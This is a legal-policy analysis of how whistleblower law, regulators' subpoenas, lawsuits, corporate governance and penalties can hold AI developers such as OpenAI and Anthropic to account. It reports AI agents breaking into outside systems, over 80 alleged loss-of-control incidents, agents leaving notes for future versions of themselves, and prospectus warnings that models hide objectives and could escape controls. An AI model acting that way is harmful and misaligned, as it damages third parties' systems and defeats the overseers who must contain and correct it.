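SB 53 protects a disclosure only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The second ground goes beyond California's general whistleblower law, which covers employees in any job but mainly protects reports of suspected lawbreaking. Under SB 53, the disclosure must go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The list does not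 include journalists or outside evaluators.

A developer may not punish an employee for a protected disclosure or use a contract to prevent one. An employee who sues has to show that the disclosure contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons. A judge can order the developer to stop retaliating, before trial if necessary, and can award the employee's legal fees. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

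### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The alleged reason was sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). Duball reported that one of them had been OpenAI's contact with METR and Redwood Research, another outside research group, in the reviews of the Hugging Face attack.

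The three researchers say that OpenAI's stated reason for firing them was a pretext. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they allege that the company punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. They also fear that it may retreat from a recent safety commitment. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In an open letter on 8 October, the researchers denied mishandling sensitive information and said the company's communications about the dismissals had made their former colleagues "afraid to speak".

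OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, which it called a "significant breach of trust". It denies dismissing them for raising safety concerns and says it has not abandoned the commitment.

Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job is to brief an evaluator can still send it a document the company has not cleared, and a company can enforce its procedures more strictly against its critics. An outsider would need to know what OpenAI had authorised the three to share, and how it had treated similar lapses by other staff, to judge between the accounts.

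SB 53 would probably not protect the three dismissed OpenAI employees for giving information to METR or Redwood Research. It could protect them for warning their managers about a catastrophic risk or a breach of the Act. News coverage of the dismissals mentions no legal claim by any of the three. If an authority subpoenas them, OpenAI normally cannot use a confidentiality agreement to stop them from answering, so the dismissals may have made three well-informed witnesses available to investigators.

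### What a subpoena can demand

Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI on 20 August under the state's consumer-protection law and gave the company until 14 September to answer. The 16 requests in *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) cover all documents about the July attack and the tests that led to it, any other case of an OpenAI agent breaking into a system, and any notes that agents left for future versions of themselves.

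The instructions are meant to prevent common ways of avoiding disclosure. OpenAI must list each document it withholds as privileged, with the date, author, recipients and legal reason, so that the state at least learns that the document exists. If someone destroyed a document, OpenAI must say who, when and why. It must also hand over earlier drafts and add to its answers as it finds more.

The riskiest request is for the name of every employee who has raised a concern about the safety of any model test. Those employees would make excellent witnesses, but OpenAI has to compile the list, so its managers would learn who had complained, and other employees who hear about it may keep their concerns to themselves. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* notes that 15 attorneys general had asked OpenAI on 3 August to ensure that nobody suffers for protected whistleblowing,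 but this helps only staff whose complaints the law protects.

Companies tend to resist requests this broad. Their lawyers typically read each request narrowly, offer to search the files of a few employees, and hand over documents in batches while they negotiate. The Next Web suggests that OpenAI could also object that none of the 16 requests mentions Alabama's consumers. The subpoena states no penalty for ignoring it.

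### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The Federal Trade Commission opened its investigation in the summer and confirmed it on 30 September, according to *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (CBS News, 2026). *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) called it the first major US regulatory action after the reports of rogue AI, though Alabama had issued its subpoena almost six weeks before the FTC's announcement.

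On 14 October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, its version of an investigative subpoena. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that each is more than 50 pages long. The demands cover documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. The Commission probably wants the marketing materials to compare what a company told customers with the company's own records.

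A spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas but declined to say more, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The only source for the Commission's further plans is an unnamed person, who told Curi that it intends to compel top executives to testify about their products and later to send demands to outside AI organisations.

The Commission can compel executives to testify and outside evaluators to produce documents. Executives who testify have to answer follow-up questions, which is harder than approving written answers drafted by lawyers. An outside evaluator may have a report or an email that a developer left out of its own response. The evaluator's promise to keep the developer's information confidential would not ordinarily excuse it from complying.

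*FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that OpenAI said it would "engage constructively with the FTC". A company that objects to a demand must first negotiate with the Commission's staff. It can then petition the Commission to cancel or narrow the demand, normally within 20 days of receiving it. The Commission generally publishes these petitions, which deters companies that want to keep an investigation secret, but this matters little once the agency has confirmed the investigation. The law restricts the Commission from publishing what it collects, so the public may see none of it unless a case follows.

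### California's subpoena and the charge of stonewalling

Sources differ on whether California announced its formal investigation in August or September 2026. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) says that Bonta served the subpoena "yesterday" and announced the investigation "last month". The release is timestamped late on 30 September, which would put the announcement in August. But Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* says that Bonta revealed the subpoena on Thursday, 1 October, which would mean that he served it on 30 September and announced the investigation earlier that month.

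Duball also dates the investigation to September. The inquiry was public by 6 September, when Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) summarised a Politico report on it. Bonta said at the time that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", so informal contact probably began before the formal inquiry.

California Attorney General Bonta sued less than seven weeks after serving the subpoena and accused OpenAI of continuing to "stonewall" his office. He alleges that the company refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and supplied only some public information, "self-serving blog posts", and redacted copies of a few dozen communications with outsiders about selected incidents.

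OpenAI spokesperson Pusateri told Boone that the company had engaged "constructively" with the attorney general's office to share information and would continue to do so. His statement does not include the number of documents OpenAI withheld or the reasons for withholding them.

Seven weeks is a short time for a large company to search its records and check them for privileged material, so a sparse first batch does not prove obstruction. The missing incident details are harder to excuse, because OpenAI had already counted its losses of control for the state and so had some record of each. The redactions also need explaining, since attorney-client privilege does not normally cover messages a company sends to outsiders. They might instead cover trade secrets, or security details that could help another attacker. No court has ruled on whether OpenAI's response was adequate.

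### Asking a judge to enforce a subpoena

If a company refuses to comply with a regulator's subpoena, the regulator generally has to ask a judge for an order, and the company risks contempt only if it disobeys that order. Under *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), a federal agency can investigate on mere suspicion, or just to make sure that nobody is breaking the law. The demand must fall within the agency's authority, be specific enough to follow, and seek relevant information. Companies seldom defeat a demand under that standard, but by contesting it they can get it narrowed and delay compliance by months.

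A court can also block a demand because of the agency's motive. In August 2025 a federal judge temporarily blocked a Federal Trade Commission demand to the media watchdog Media Matters because she found it was probably retaliation for the group's speech. A nonprofit that criticises the government's AI policy could try the same argument if the Commission sends it a demand. The argument would be weaker for a developer whose AI agents broke into other companies' systems.

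Bonta could have asked a California court to enforce his subpoena, but coverage of the dispute mentions no such request. Suing gave him another way to get the evidence.

### Discovery

In discovery, each side can demand documents, written answers, access to computer systems, and depositions, which are sworn interviews before trial. Private plaintiffs depend on discovery because they generally cannot compel a company to produce anything before they sue. In California, a plaintiff can send its first requests within weeks of delivering the complaint, and a demurrer, which challenges whether the complaint is legally sufficient, does not automatically stop discovery. However, the state of California had to sue before it had seen most of the evidence, and it made the allegations in its complaint "based on information and belief". OpenAI can now also demand evidence from the state.

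Privilege is the strongest protection for a company's internal discussions. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that attorney-client privilege can cover what employees tell a company's lawyers during an internal investigation, but not the underlying facts. An OpenAI engineer could refuse to describe a conversation with the company's lawyers about the attack but would have to say whether a monitoring alert went off.

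A company cannot make an ordinary safety review secret just by having lawyers commission it. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, because the bank already had a contract with the firm and would have needed a similar report for business reasons. OpenAI told TechCrunch in August that it was reviewing the Hugging Face attack with outside advisers and would give authorities a technical report and publish its findings, according to The Next Web. Plaintiffs can use what OpenAI publishes, and will probably ask courts to order OpenAI to hand over the drafts and interviews behind it.

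Trade secrets get weaker protection. California law denies the trade-secret privilege if allowing it would conceal fraud or otherwise cause injustice. A judge can also order a company to disclose trade secrets under conditions, such as letting only the other side's lawyers and experts see them, or requiring experts to inspect code on a computer with no internet connection. These conditions suit AI cases fairly well, since a court rarely needs to publish a hacking method to decide whether a company contained it properly. But they also keep the evidence from the public and from other developers who could learn from it.

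Senior executives can often avoid depositions at first. Under *Liberty Mutual v. Superior Court* (1992), a plaintiff in California who wants to question the head of a large company normally has to show that the person has unique knowledge, or question lower-ranking witnesses first. It would be hard to show that Altman had unique knowledge if he had only received summaries of the tests, and easier if he had personally approved running them without certain safeguards.

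### Testimony at trial

At trial, lawyers can also cross-examine witnesses in public and make them explain awkward emails in front of the judge or jury. Cross-examination in *Musk v. OpenAI* has already put evidence about the company's leadership on the public record.

California judges can seal an exhibit only if an interest such as a trade secret outweighs the public's right to see it, so it is hard to hide evidence that matters to the outcome. Settling is a company's surest way to avoid testifying. Character Technologies and Google settled the *Garcia* case, and nobody from either company had to explain their safety decisions to a jury. A government that settles a case under the Unfair Competition Law can insist on publishing findings or documents. Families who need the money have less leverage to demand this.

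### Does legal exposure make companies write less down?

The prospect of disclosure in lawsuits may discourage companies from putting safety concerns in writing. The most damaging evidence in a safety case is often a frank warning from the company's own staff, such as the internal reports about Google's early chatbot in *Garcia*. If such warnings keep turning up in lawsuits, managers may tell employees to raise concerns by phone, and engineers reading about an incident later would know less about what went wrong.

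Courts can punish a company for destroying records once it expects a lawsuit, but they cannot recover warnings that nobody wrote down. In *United States v. Google* (2024), an antitrust case, Judge Amit Mehta criticised the company for going to great lengths to avoid creating a paper trail. Google had set many employee chats to disappear after 24 hours, and had taught staff to copy lawyers into sensitive emails so that it could claim privilege. Mehta imposed no penalty, but in a separate antitrust case brought by the games company Epic, another judge let the jury assume that the deleted chats would have hurt Google's case.

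Developers need safety records, unlike chats about competitors. A company can't fix a faulty test environment without logs, and it needs test results to show a court that it took reasonable care. Legal exposure is therefore more likely to suppress opinions, such as "we are not ready to release this", than measurements. Losing those opinions would still be serious, because they are often evidence of what the company believed the measurements meant.

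The risk looks greater for outside evaluators, who at most companies work by invitation. If the Federal Trade Commission demands an evaluator's files, the developer may show that evaluator less next time. OpenAI's stated reason for its dismissals was a breach of confidentiality procedures, and nobody has shown that fear of lawsuits played a part. The dismissals do show how easily a company can cut off the people who pass information to evaluators.

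Much of the objection doesn't apply when disclosure is compulsory. If a statute requires a company to record its tests and show them to an auditor, failing to keep records is itself a breach, and the company can't reduce its legal exposure by keeping outsiders away. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. But compulsion is a poor way to obtain candid judgements, because a law can't make engineers write down their private doubts.

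Other industries protect some of that candour. Pilots can report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA and, in most cases, avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. US law also keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of an accident out of damages suits, but leaves its factual findings available. California's courts offer AI companies no similar protection. In *Cloud v. Superior Court* (1996), an appeals court refused to recognise a privilege for a company's critical analysis of itself.

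Admitting errors does not always lead to more lawsuits. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) reports that new claims against the University of Michigan's hospitals fell from about 7 to 4.5 a month per 100,000 patient encounters after the hospitals began admitting errors to patients and offering compensation. The study had no comparison group, and an AI developer can face government penalties as well as claims from injured people, so the result is only a reason to doubt that disclosure must be expensive.

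A similar protection for AI companies should cover the analysis done after an incident but leave logs, test results and earlier warnings open to discovery. A broader protection would invite abuse. For years, tobacco companies ran sensitive research through their lawyers to claim privilege over it, until courts in the 1990s forced them to disclose much of it. The White House task force's proposal to limit regulatory liability for companies that report incidents carries a similar risk. If the limit covers the incident as well as the report, a developer could escape responsibility for the carelessness that allowed a break-in by reporting it promptly.

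## Can companies and their leaders be held to a stated mission?

If a charity controls an AI company, a state attorney general can hold the company to the charity's mission. Investors can sue over false statements about a mission, but only to recover their own losses. Members of the public usually can do neither. Elon Musk, an early donor to OpenAI, tried to enforce its mission and lost in May 2026 because he sued too late.

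### Musk v. OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop advanced AI for the benefit of humanity. Musk gave it $38 million over several years and left its board in 2018. The next year OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary, and Microsoft had invested $13 billion by 2023. Musk sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman in federal court in August 2024 and added Microsoft as a defendant that November.

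Musk's main claim was breach of charitable trust. Someone who accepts money for a charitable purpose must use it for that purpose, and Musk argued that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity into a business. He also claimed unjust enrichment, meaning they had unfairly profited from the change. Brockman revealed at trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk also accused Microsoft of helping Altman and Brockman.

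OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk's donations came with no conditions, so there was no trust to enforce. They said he had supported a for-profit arm, had wanted to control it, and was suing to hurt a competitor of his company xAI. Musk asked for up to $150 billion for OpenAI's nonprofit, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and the end of the for-profit company (Michigan Public, *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, 2026). None of these remedies would have directly changed how OpenAI tests its models.

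### Why the court never decided whether OpenAI broke its promise

On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, the jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was advisory, because judges decide claims of this kind, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the case.

A plaintiff had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two years for unjust enrichment, according to FindLaw. The time generally starts when the plaintiff learns of the wrong, or should have. The American Bazaar gives the resulting cut-off dates as 5 August 2021 for the trust claim, 5 August 2022 for unjust enrichment, and 14 November 2021 for the claim against Microsoft, which Musk had added later. If Musk knew of the alleged wrong before a claim's cut-off date, he had sued too late on that claim. He said he realised only in 2022, when OpenAI had a $20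 billion valuation, that it was operating as a business. OpenAI offered evidence that he knew by 2021, and the jury believed it.

Under the verdict form, jurors were to skip the questions about fault if they found the claims late, according to Exlitem. Local News Matters reports that the claim against Microsoft failed because it depended on the trust claim. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that jurors also never considered OpenAI's argument that Musk had behaved improperly by trying to hire its employees for a rival business. The verdict doesn't support what either side said about it. OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, said the finding confirmed that the suit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", while Musk wrote that the only open question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity.

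Time limits on lawsuits make a gradual change of mission hard to challenge. If a donor sues at the first sign of change, the organisation will argue that it has not abandoned its mission yet, but a donor who waits for clear proof may miss the deadline. California's attorney general has more time, because state law gives the office ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust.

### What the trial revealed about safety

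Musk's lawyer Steven Molo argued that OpenAI abandoned its commitment to safety after a $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023, but the best-known evidence was about money and control. Brockman had to read aloud from his private journal. Florida Attorney General Uthmeier's complaint against OpenAI, filed two weeks after the verdict, quotes an entry about switching to a for-profit: "Making the money for us sounds great and all." Uthmeier uses the entries to argue that, as early as 2017, OpenAI planned to make a profit. The entries help show motive but do not describe a decision to skip a test or release an unsafe model.

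Two former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, testified about the board's decision to fire Altman in November 2023. The board said at the time that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Candor matters for safety because directors cannot supervise risky work if the chief executive gives them an incomplete account of it. Altman returned within days, and both women lost their seats. The episode suggests that a board's legal power to dismiss an executive may have little effect if employees and investors want the executive back.

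Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports that Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, because the ruling set a precedent "to loot charities". Later news coverage mentions neither a filing nor a ruling. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, explains that an appeal would be difficult because the jury decided a factual question, when Musk learned of the change, and the judge found substantial evidence for its answer. Appeals courts rarely overturn such findings. Even a successful appeal would probably only reopen the case. Law professor Shubha Ghosh doubted that a court would ever reach the main issues, according to Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Weighs in on a Possible Appeal by Elon Musk*.

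### What Delaware and California obtained

Two attorneys general had already secured, without a trial, part of what Musk wanted. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in the state. Both offices reviewed OpenAI's proposed restructuring, which would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. OpenAI changed the plan, and in October 2025 the attorneys general agreed not to object.

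The terms appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and in a memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025). The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the directors of the business, OpenAI Group PBC. The business is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

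On safety and security issues, the directors of OpenAI's business may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". OpenAI had to put this rule in the business's certificate of incorporation, so a director who traded safety for revenue would breach a legal duty. But the memorandum doesn't define a safety issue, so executives could call a model's release date a commercial decision, even if an earlier date leaves less time for testing.

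The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. It effectively has the right to approve the business's actions on safety, and it can order safeguards or stop a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the business's board but can attend its meetings and must receive the information its directors get. Because the committee's authority covers development, it could probably have intervened in the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. However, the memorandum that gives the committee its power to act does not require it to review any particular test or to tell the attorney general what it decides.

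OpenAI also has to give California at least 21 days' written notice before the Foundation agrees to any of the following:

- a change of control of the business
- a change to its mission
- a loss of the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors, or a material reduction in the rights of its special shares
- a move of either headquarters out of California

The attorney general can hire experts to examine such a change at the Foundation's expense. OpenAI must also give advance notice of material changes to the safety committee's authority, though the memorandum does not specify how many days. Delaware's announcement similarly mentions notice of significant changes in governance. The California memorandum does not require notice of a dangerous test or an escaped agent, but Bonta's office could ask about those at its meetings with OpenAI's senior managers, which are held at least quarterly.

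A San Francisco court resolves disputes over the memorandum, and neither side can end the memorandum alone. The memorandum sets no penalty, so Bonta would most likely ask a judge to order OpenAI to comply. He also agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI's information was accurate and left out nothing material. If OpenAI did not meet that condition, he could argue that his agreement not to object no longer holds.

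Critics disagree about how much the two states achieved. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the restructuring, counted 20 concessions, and its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls the result "a substantial improvement" on the first proposal, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff said the attorneys general could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), another critic, Weissman, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The terms do little to address Weissman's objection, since only two of the Foundation's directors have to stay off the business's board, and any who serve on both would be supervising themselves.

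It is unclear whether either office has invoked these terms. Bonta's suit over the Hugging Face attack relies instead on consumer-protection and nuisance law, as the memorandum allows. Those laws fit his case better because the memorandum's most relevant promise is only that OpenAI will "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others".

### When an executive is personally liable

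A company is legally separate from the people who run it, so its chief executive is not automatically liable for its actions. Courts make exceptions on three main grounds.

Executives are liable for wrongs they personally take part in, even when they act for the company. In *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986), the directors of a housing association ordered a resident to remove the outdoor lights she had put up after a burglary. An intruder attacked her the same night. The California Supreme Court let her sue the directors personally for negligence. By the same reasoning, an AI executive who ordered engineers to switch off a monitoring system would be easier to sue than one who never knew about the order.

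Under consumer-protection law, the Federal Trade Commission can also get an injunction against an executive who took part in a deceptive practice or only had the authority to control it. To make the executive pay, it generally must also show that they knew of the deception, were recklessly indifferent to it, or deliberately avoided finding out. The Commission used this power in a case against Drizly, an alcohol delivery company whose security failures exposed the data of about 2.5 million people. Its 2023 order also binds the chief executive, James Cory Rellas, who must set up a security programme at certain future companies he runs. A similar order could continue to bind an AI executive who moves to another laboratory.

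Fraud is the third ground. An executive who knowingly makes a false statement to get someone to act on it is liable for the harm that follows, whether or not the company is liable too.

Florida's case against Altman relies mostly on his alleged participation and control. The state alleges that he "personally directed the design, development, safety policies, and deployment" of ChatGPT, chose which features went into production, and benefited from those decisions. The claim is strongest for things he said himself, such as his comparison of GPT-5 to a team of experts with doctorates. To hold him liable for a rushed test or a missing age check, the state would need evidence beyond his job title, such as emails, minutes or witnesses showing that he made or approved the decision.

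Florida must also show that its courts have power over Altman, who lives in California. In *Doe v. Thompson* (1993), the Florida Supreme Court held that the state's courts could not hear a woman's suit against the president of the company behind 7-Eleven over an attack at one of its Florida stores, because he had acted only for the company and from outside the state. The court left open the possibility of such suits in cases of fraud or other intentional misconduct. It is therefore surprising that Florida named Altman in its negligence claims but not in its fraud claim. The state's best answer is that he took part in deliberate deception aimed at Floridians, which it also alleges under its consumer law.

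The September ruling that returned the case to state court did not address Altman's liability. Even if Florida wins damages against him, he might not pay them himself, because large companies usually buy insurance for their executives and promise to cover many of their legal costs.

### How selling shares changes the position

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, like OpenAI's business, but it has no charity above it for an attorney general to supervise. Its directors also have a looser duty than OpenAI's, who must ignore profit when they decide safety issues. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its public purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

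Delaware law makes that balance hard to challenge. A director's decision generally stands if it was informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgment could have approved it. Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and they normally need to own 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Anthropic (2026) reports a valuation of $965 billion in May, so 2 percent would have been worth about $19 billion. After the company listed in November at $83 a share, about 24,100 shares were enough. Many more investors can therefore sue, but most of them bought the shares to make money.

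Anthropic's main internal protection is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes it as the company's main innovation on the ordinary public benefit form. The Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. But the founders hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders can overrule the Trust if employees side with them. According to *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* (Law360), the company warns that ordinary shareholders may find it difficult to replace directors and managers. This insulates the founders from investors, whether those investors want more safety work or less.

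Listing also increases a company's liability for false statements about safety. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in the offering can sue if the registration statement, which contains the prospectus, was materially false or misleading when it took effect. The company is liable even for an honest mistake. Its directors, the executives who signed and the banks that sold the shares are also liable unless they can show they took reasonable care to check the statement. Anthropic and some existing stockholders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. Buyers could recover at most the total price, about $93.5 billion, under section 11.

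Investors usually rely on Rule 10b-5, the general ban on securities fraud, to sue over statements a company makes outside its offering documents, such as in a speech or a blog post. They must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that the truth lowered the share price when it came out. An individual can lose such a case, as Musk did when a jury found against him in a class action by Twitter investors, who said he had tried to manipulate the company's share price before he bought it. *Elon Musk Appeals Order Mostly Upholding Verdict In Stock-Price Manipulation Case* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that he has appealed.

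Shareholders can also sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to supervise a danger central to its business. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed such a suit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker linked to a fatal listeria outbreak, because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. An AI company's board could face the same claim if it never received reports on escaped agents, and any damages would go to the company.

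### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic devoted about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in its S-1 filing to risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) quotes its warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company adds that its models write a growing share of its code and perform more of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work or escape the company's controls. Models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by hiding their objectives, and Anthropic's ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". Anthropic doubts that the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic accident.

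Such warnings do not excuse Anthropic from describing present facts accurately. A federal appeals court held in *In re Alphabet* (2021) that investors could sue Google's parent company for presenting privacy failures as only a possibility after its staff had found a flaw that exposed users' data. Anthropic's models had already broken into outside systems when it filed its prospectus. If the prospectus said only that such incidents "could" happen, an investor could make the same argument. Anthropic's best reply would be that it had publicly disclosed several of these incidents before it sold any shares.

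Anthropic promises less about safety in the filing than its public statements might suggest. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it but will slow frontier model development only if the whole industry does. He also thinks the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Anthropic may be cautious partly because Congress excluded initial public offerings from a law that shields many corporate forecasts from investor suits, so an ambitious safety target carries more legal risk in a prospectus than in a later annual report.

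*Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns its safety views may bring "disproportionate regulatory action" and its dispute with the Pentagon could damage its reputation. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, a divided appeals court upheld the label in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to reconsider. The Federal Trade Commission sent Anthropic a demand for documents 12 days before the IPO filing, so an investor suit could also examine how fully the company described that investigation.

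It is unclear whether any investor has sued over the prospectus. Trading began only on 19 November, and someone who bought at $83 cannot recover damages under section 11 unless the shares fall below that price.

### Whose losses does each route protect?

| Route | Who can sue | Who benefits from the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | Attorney general; sometimes a donor | The charity |
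| OpenAI's memorandum with California | California's attorney general | The public, through a court order |
| Consumer-protection claim against an executive | Attorney general; often consumers | Consumers, and the state if it wins penalties |
| Challenge to a public benefit corporation's balance of interests | Stockholders with enough shares | People the company affects, if a court orders a change |
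| Suit over directors' failure to supervise | Stockholders on the company's behalf | The company |
| Securities claim | Investors who bought the shares | Those investors |

These groups can want opposite things. Suppose a developer finds that a new model sometimes breaks out of its test environment, and that fixing the problem would delay a release worth $10 billion in sales. The delay would benefit the public and any donor who gave money for safe AI. Many investors would prefer that the company release the model and disclose the risk. If the company does so honestly and the model later attacks a hospital, investors probably have no securities claim, even if their shares collapse. The hospital, which never agreed to the risk, would have to rely on claims of negligence or public nuisance.

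A securities judgment can even reduce the money available for a company's mission. The company pays the judgment, so its current shareholders bear the cost. University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* reports that OpenAI is preparing to list its shares, and that Microsoft owns 27 percent of the business and other investors and employees own 47 percent. The OpenAI Foundation, the charity responsible for the company's safety mission, owns the remaining 26 percent. If OpenAI had to compensate investors for misleading them about safety after listing, the Foundation would bear about a quarter of the cost.

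## Are the penalties and court orders strong enough to deter?

The state penalties are probably too small to deter a large AI developer if courts count each incident as one violation. Eighty loss-of-control incidents would cost OpenAI at most $80 million under the most expensive of three state laws, which is less than a day's revenue. The total could reach billions if a court counted each user as a violation instead. An injunction can cost a company more than most fines because it can delay a product, but judges are reluctant to supervise technical work.

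### When a penalty deters

Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) set out the standard economic model of deterrence. A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if p × F > G, where p is the probability of being penalized, F is the size of the penalty, and G is the gain from breaking the rule.

- F is the size of the penalty, plus anything else the company loses because of the case, such as legal fees and customers.
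- p is the probability that the company has to pay. It combines the chances that an authority discovers the breach, decides to sue and wins.
- G is the gain from the breach, such as the cost of a precaution the company skipped and the profit from an earlier release.

Suppose a developer gains $100 million by skipping a safeguard. If an authority has a 50 percent chance of discovering this, a 40 percent chance of suing if it does, and a 50 percent chance of winning the suit, the developer has a 10 percent chance of being penalized. The penalty then has to exceed $1 billion to deter the developer. Incident reports and whistleblower protection raise the chance of a penalty, so they can deter as much as a larger fine.

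Delay weakens a penalty. If a company earns 10 percent a year on its money, a $100 million fine that it pays in seven years costs it about $51 million in today's terms. Insurance also weakens deterrence, at least until premiums rise. But California bars insurers from covering penalties or restitution in an Unfair Competition Law case brought by the attorney general, so insurance mainly weakens the deterrent effect of damages.

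As Shavell argued, a company also cannot lose more than it is worth. With these effects included, the condition becomes:

p × (1 − s) × min(F, W) ÷ (1 + r)^t > G

Here s is the share that insurance pays, W is the company's total worth, r is its yearly return and t is the number of years before the company pays. Once F exceeds W, raising the penalty does not increase deterrence. According to a source quoted in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet, so it could pay any fine that seems likely today.

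No developer chooses to lose control of its agents, so the model, which treats a breach as a choice, doesn't fit this case. Developers do choose how much to spend on containing and monitoring their agents, and a penalty deters only if it changes that decision.

### What 80 incidents would cost

California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times. The table shows the total penalty for 80 incidents if a court counted each as one violation by one defendant and imposed the maximum. It then shows the total for one million affected users, counted the same way. The Florida Attorney General alleges that ChatGPT has "millions of users" in that state alone. The totals are illustrative because no court has found a violation and California has not sought penalties under SB 53.

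| Law and maximum per violation | 80 incidents | One million users |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: $1 million | $80 million | $1 trillion |
| California's Unfair Competition Law: $2,500 | $200,000 | $2.5 billion |
| Florida's consumer-protection law: $10,000 | $800,000 | $10 billion |

Forlini reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of November. The figure comes from anonymous sources and is extrapolated from a shorter period, but it is good enough for a comparison. At that rate, OpenAI earns $80 million in about 14 hours, $800,000 in eight minutes and $200,000 in two minutes. California has sued two OpenAI entities, which could double the smallest figure to $400,000. Under the $10 million maximum that lawmakers removed from SB 53, the 80 incidents could have cost $800 million, or about six days' revenue.

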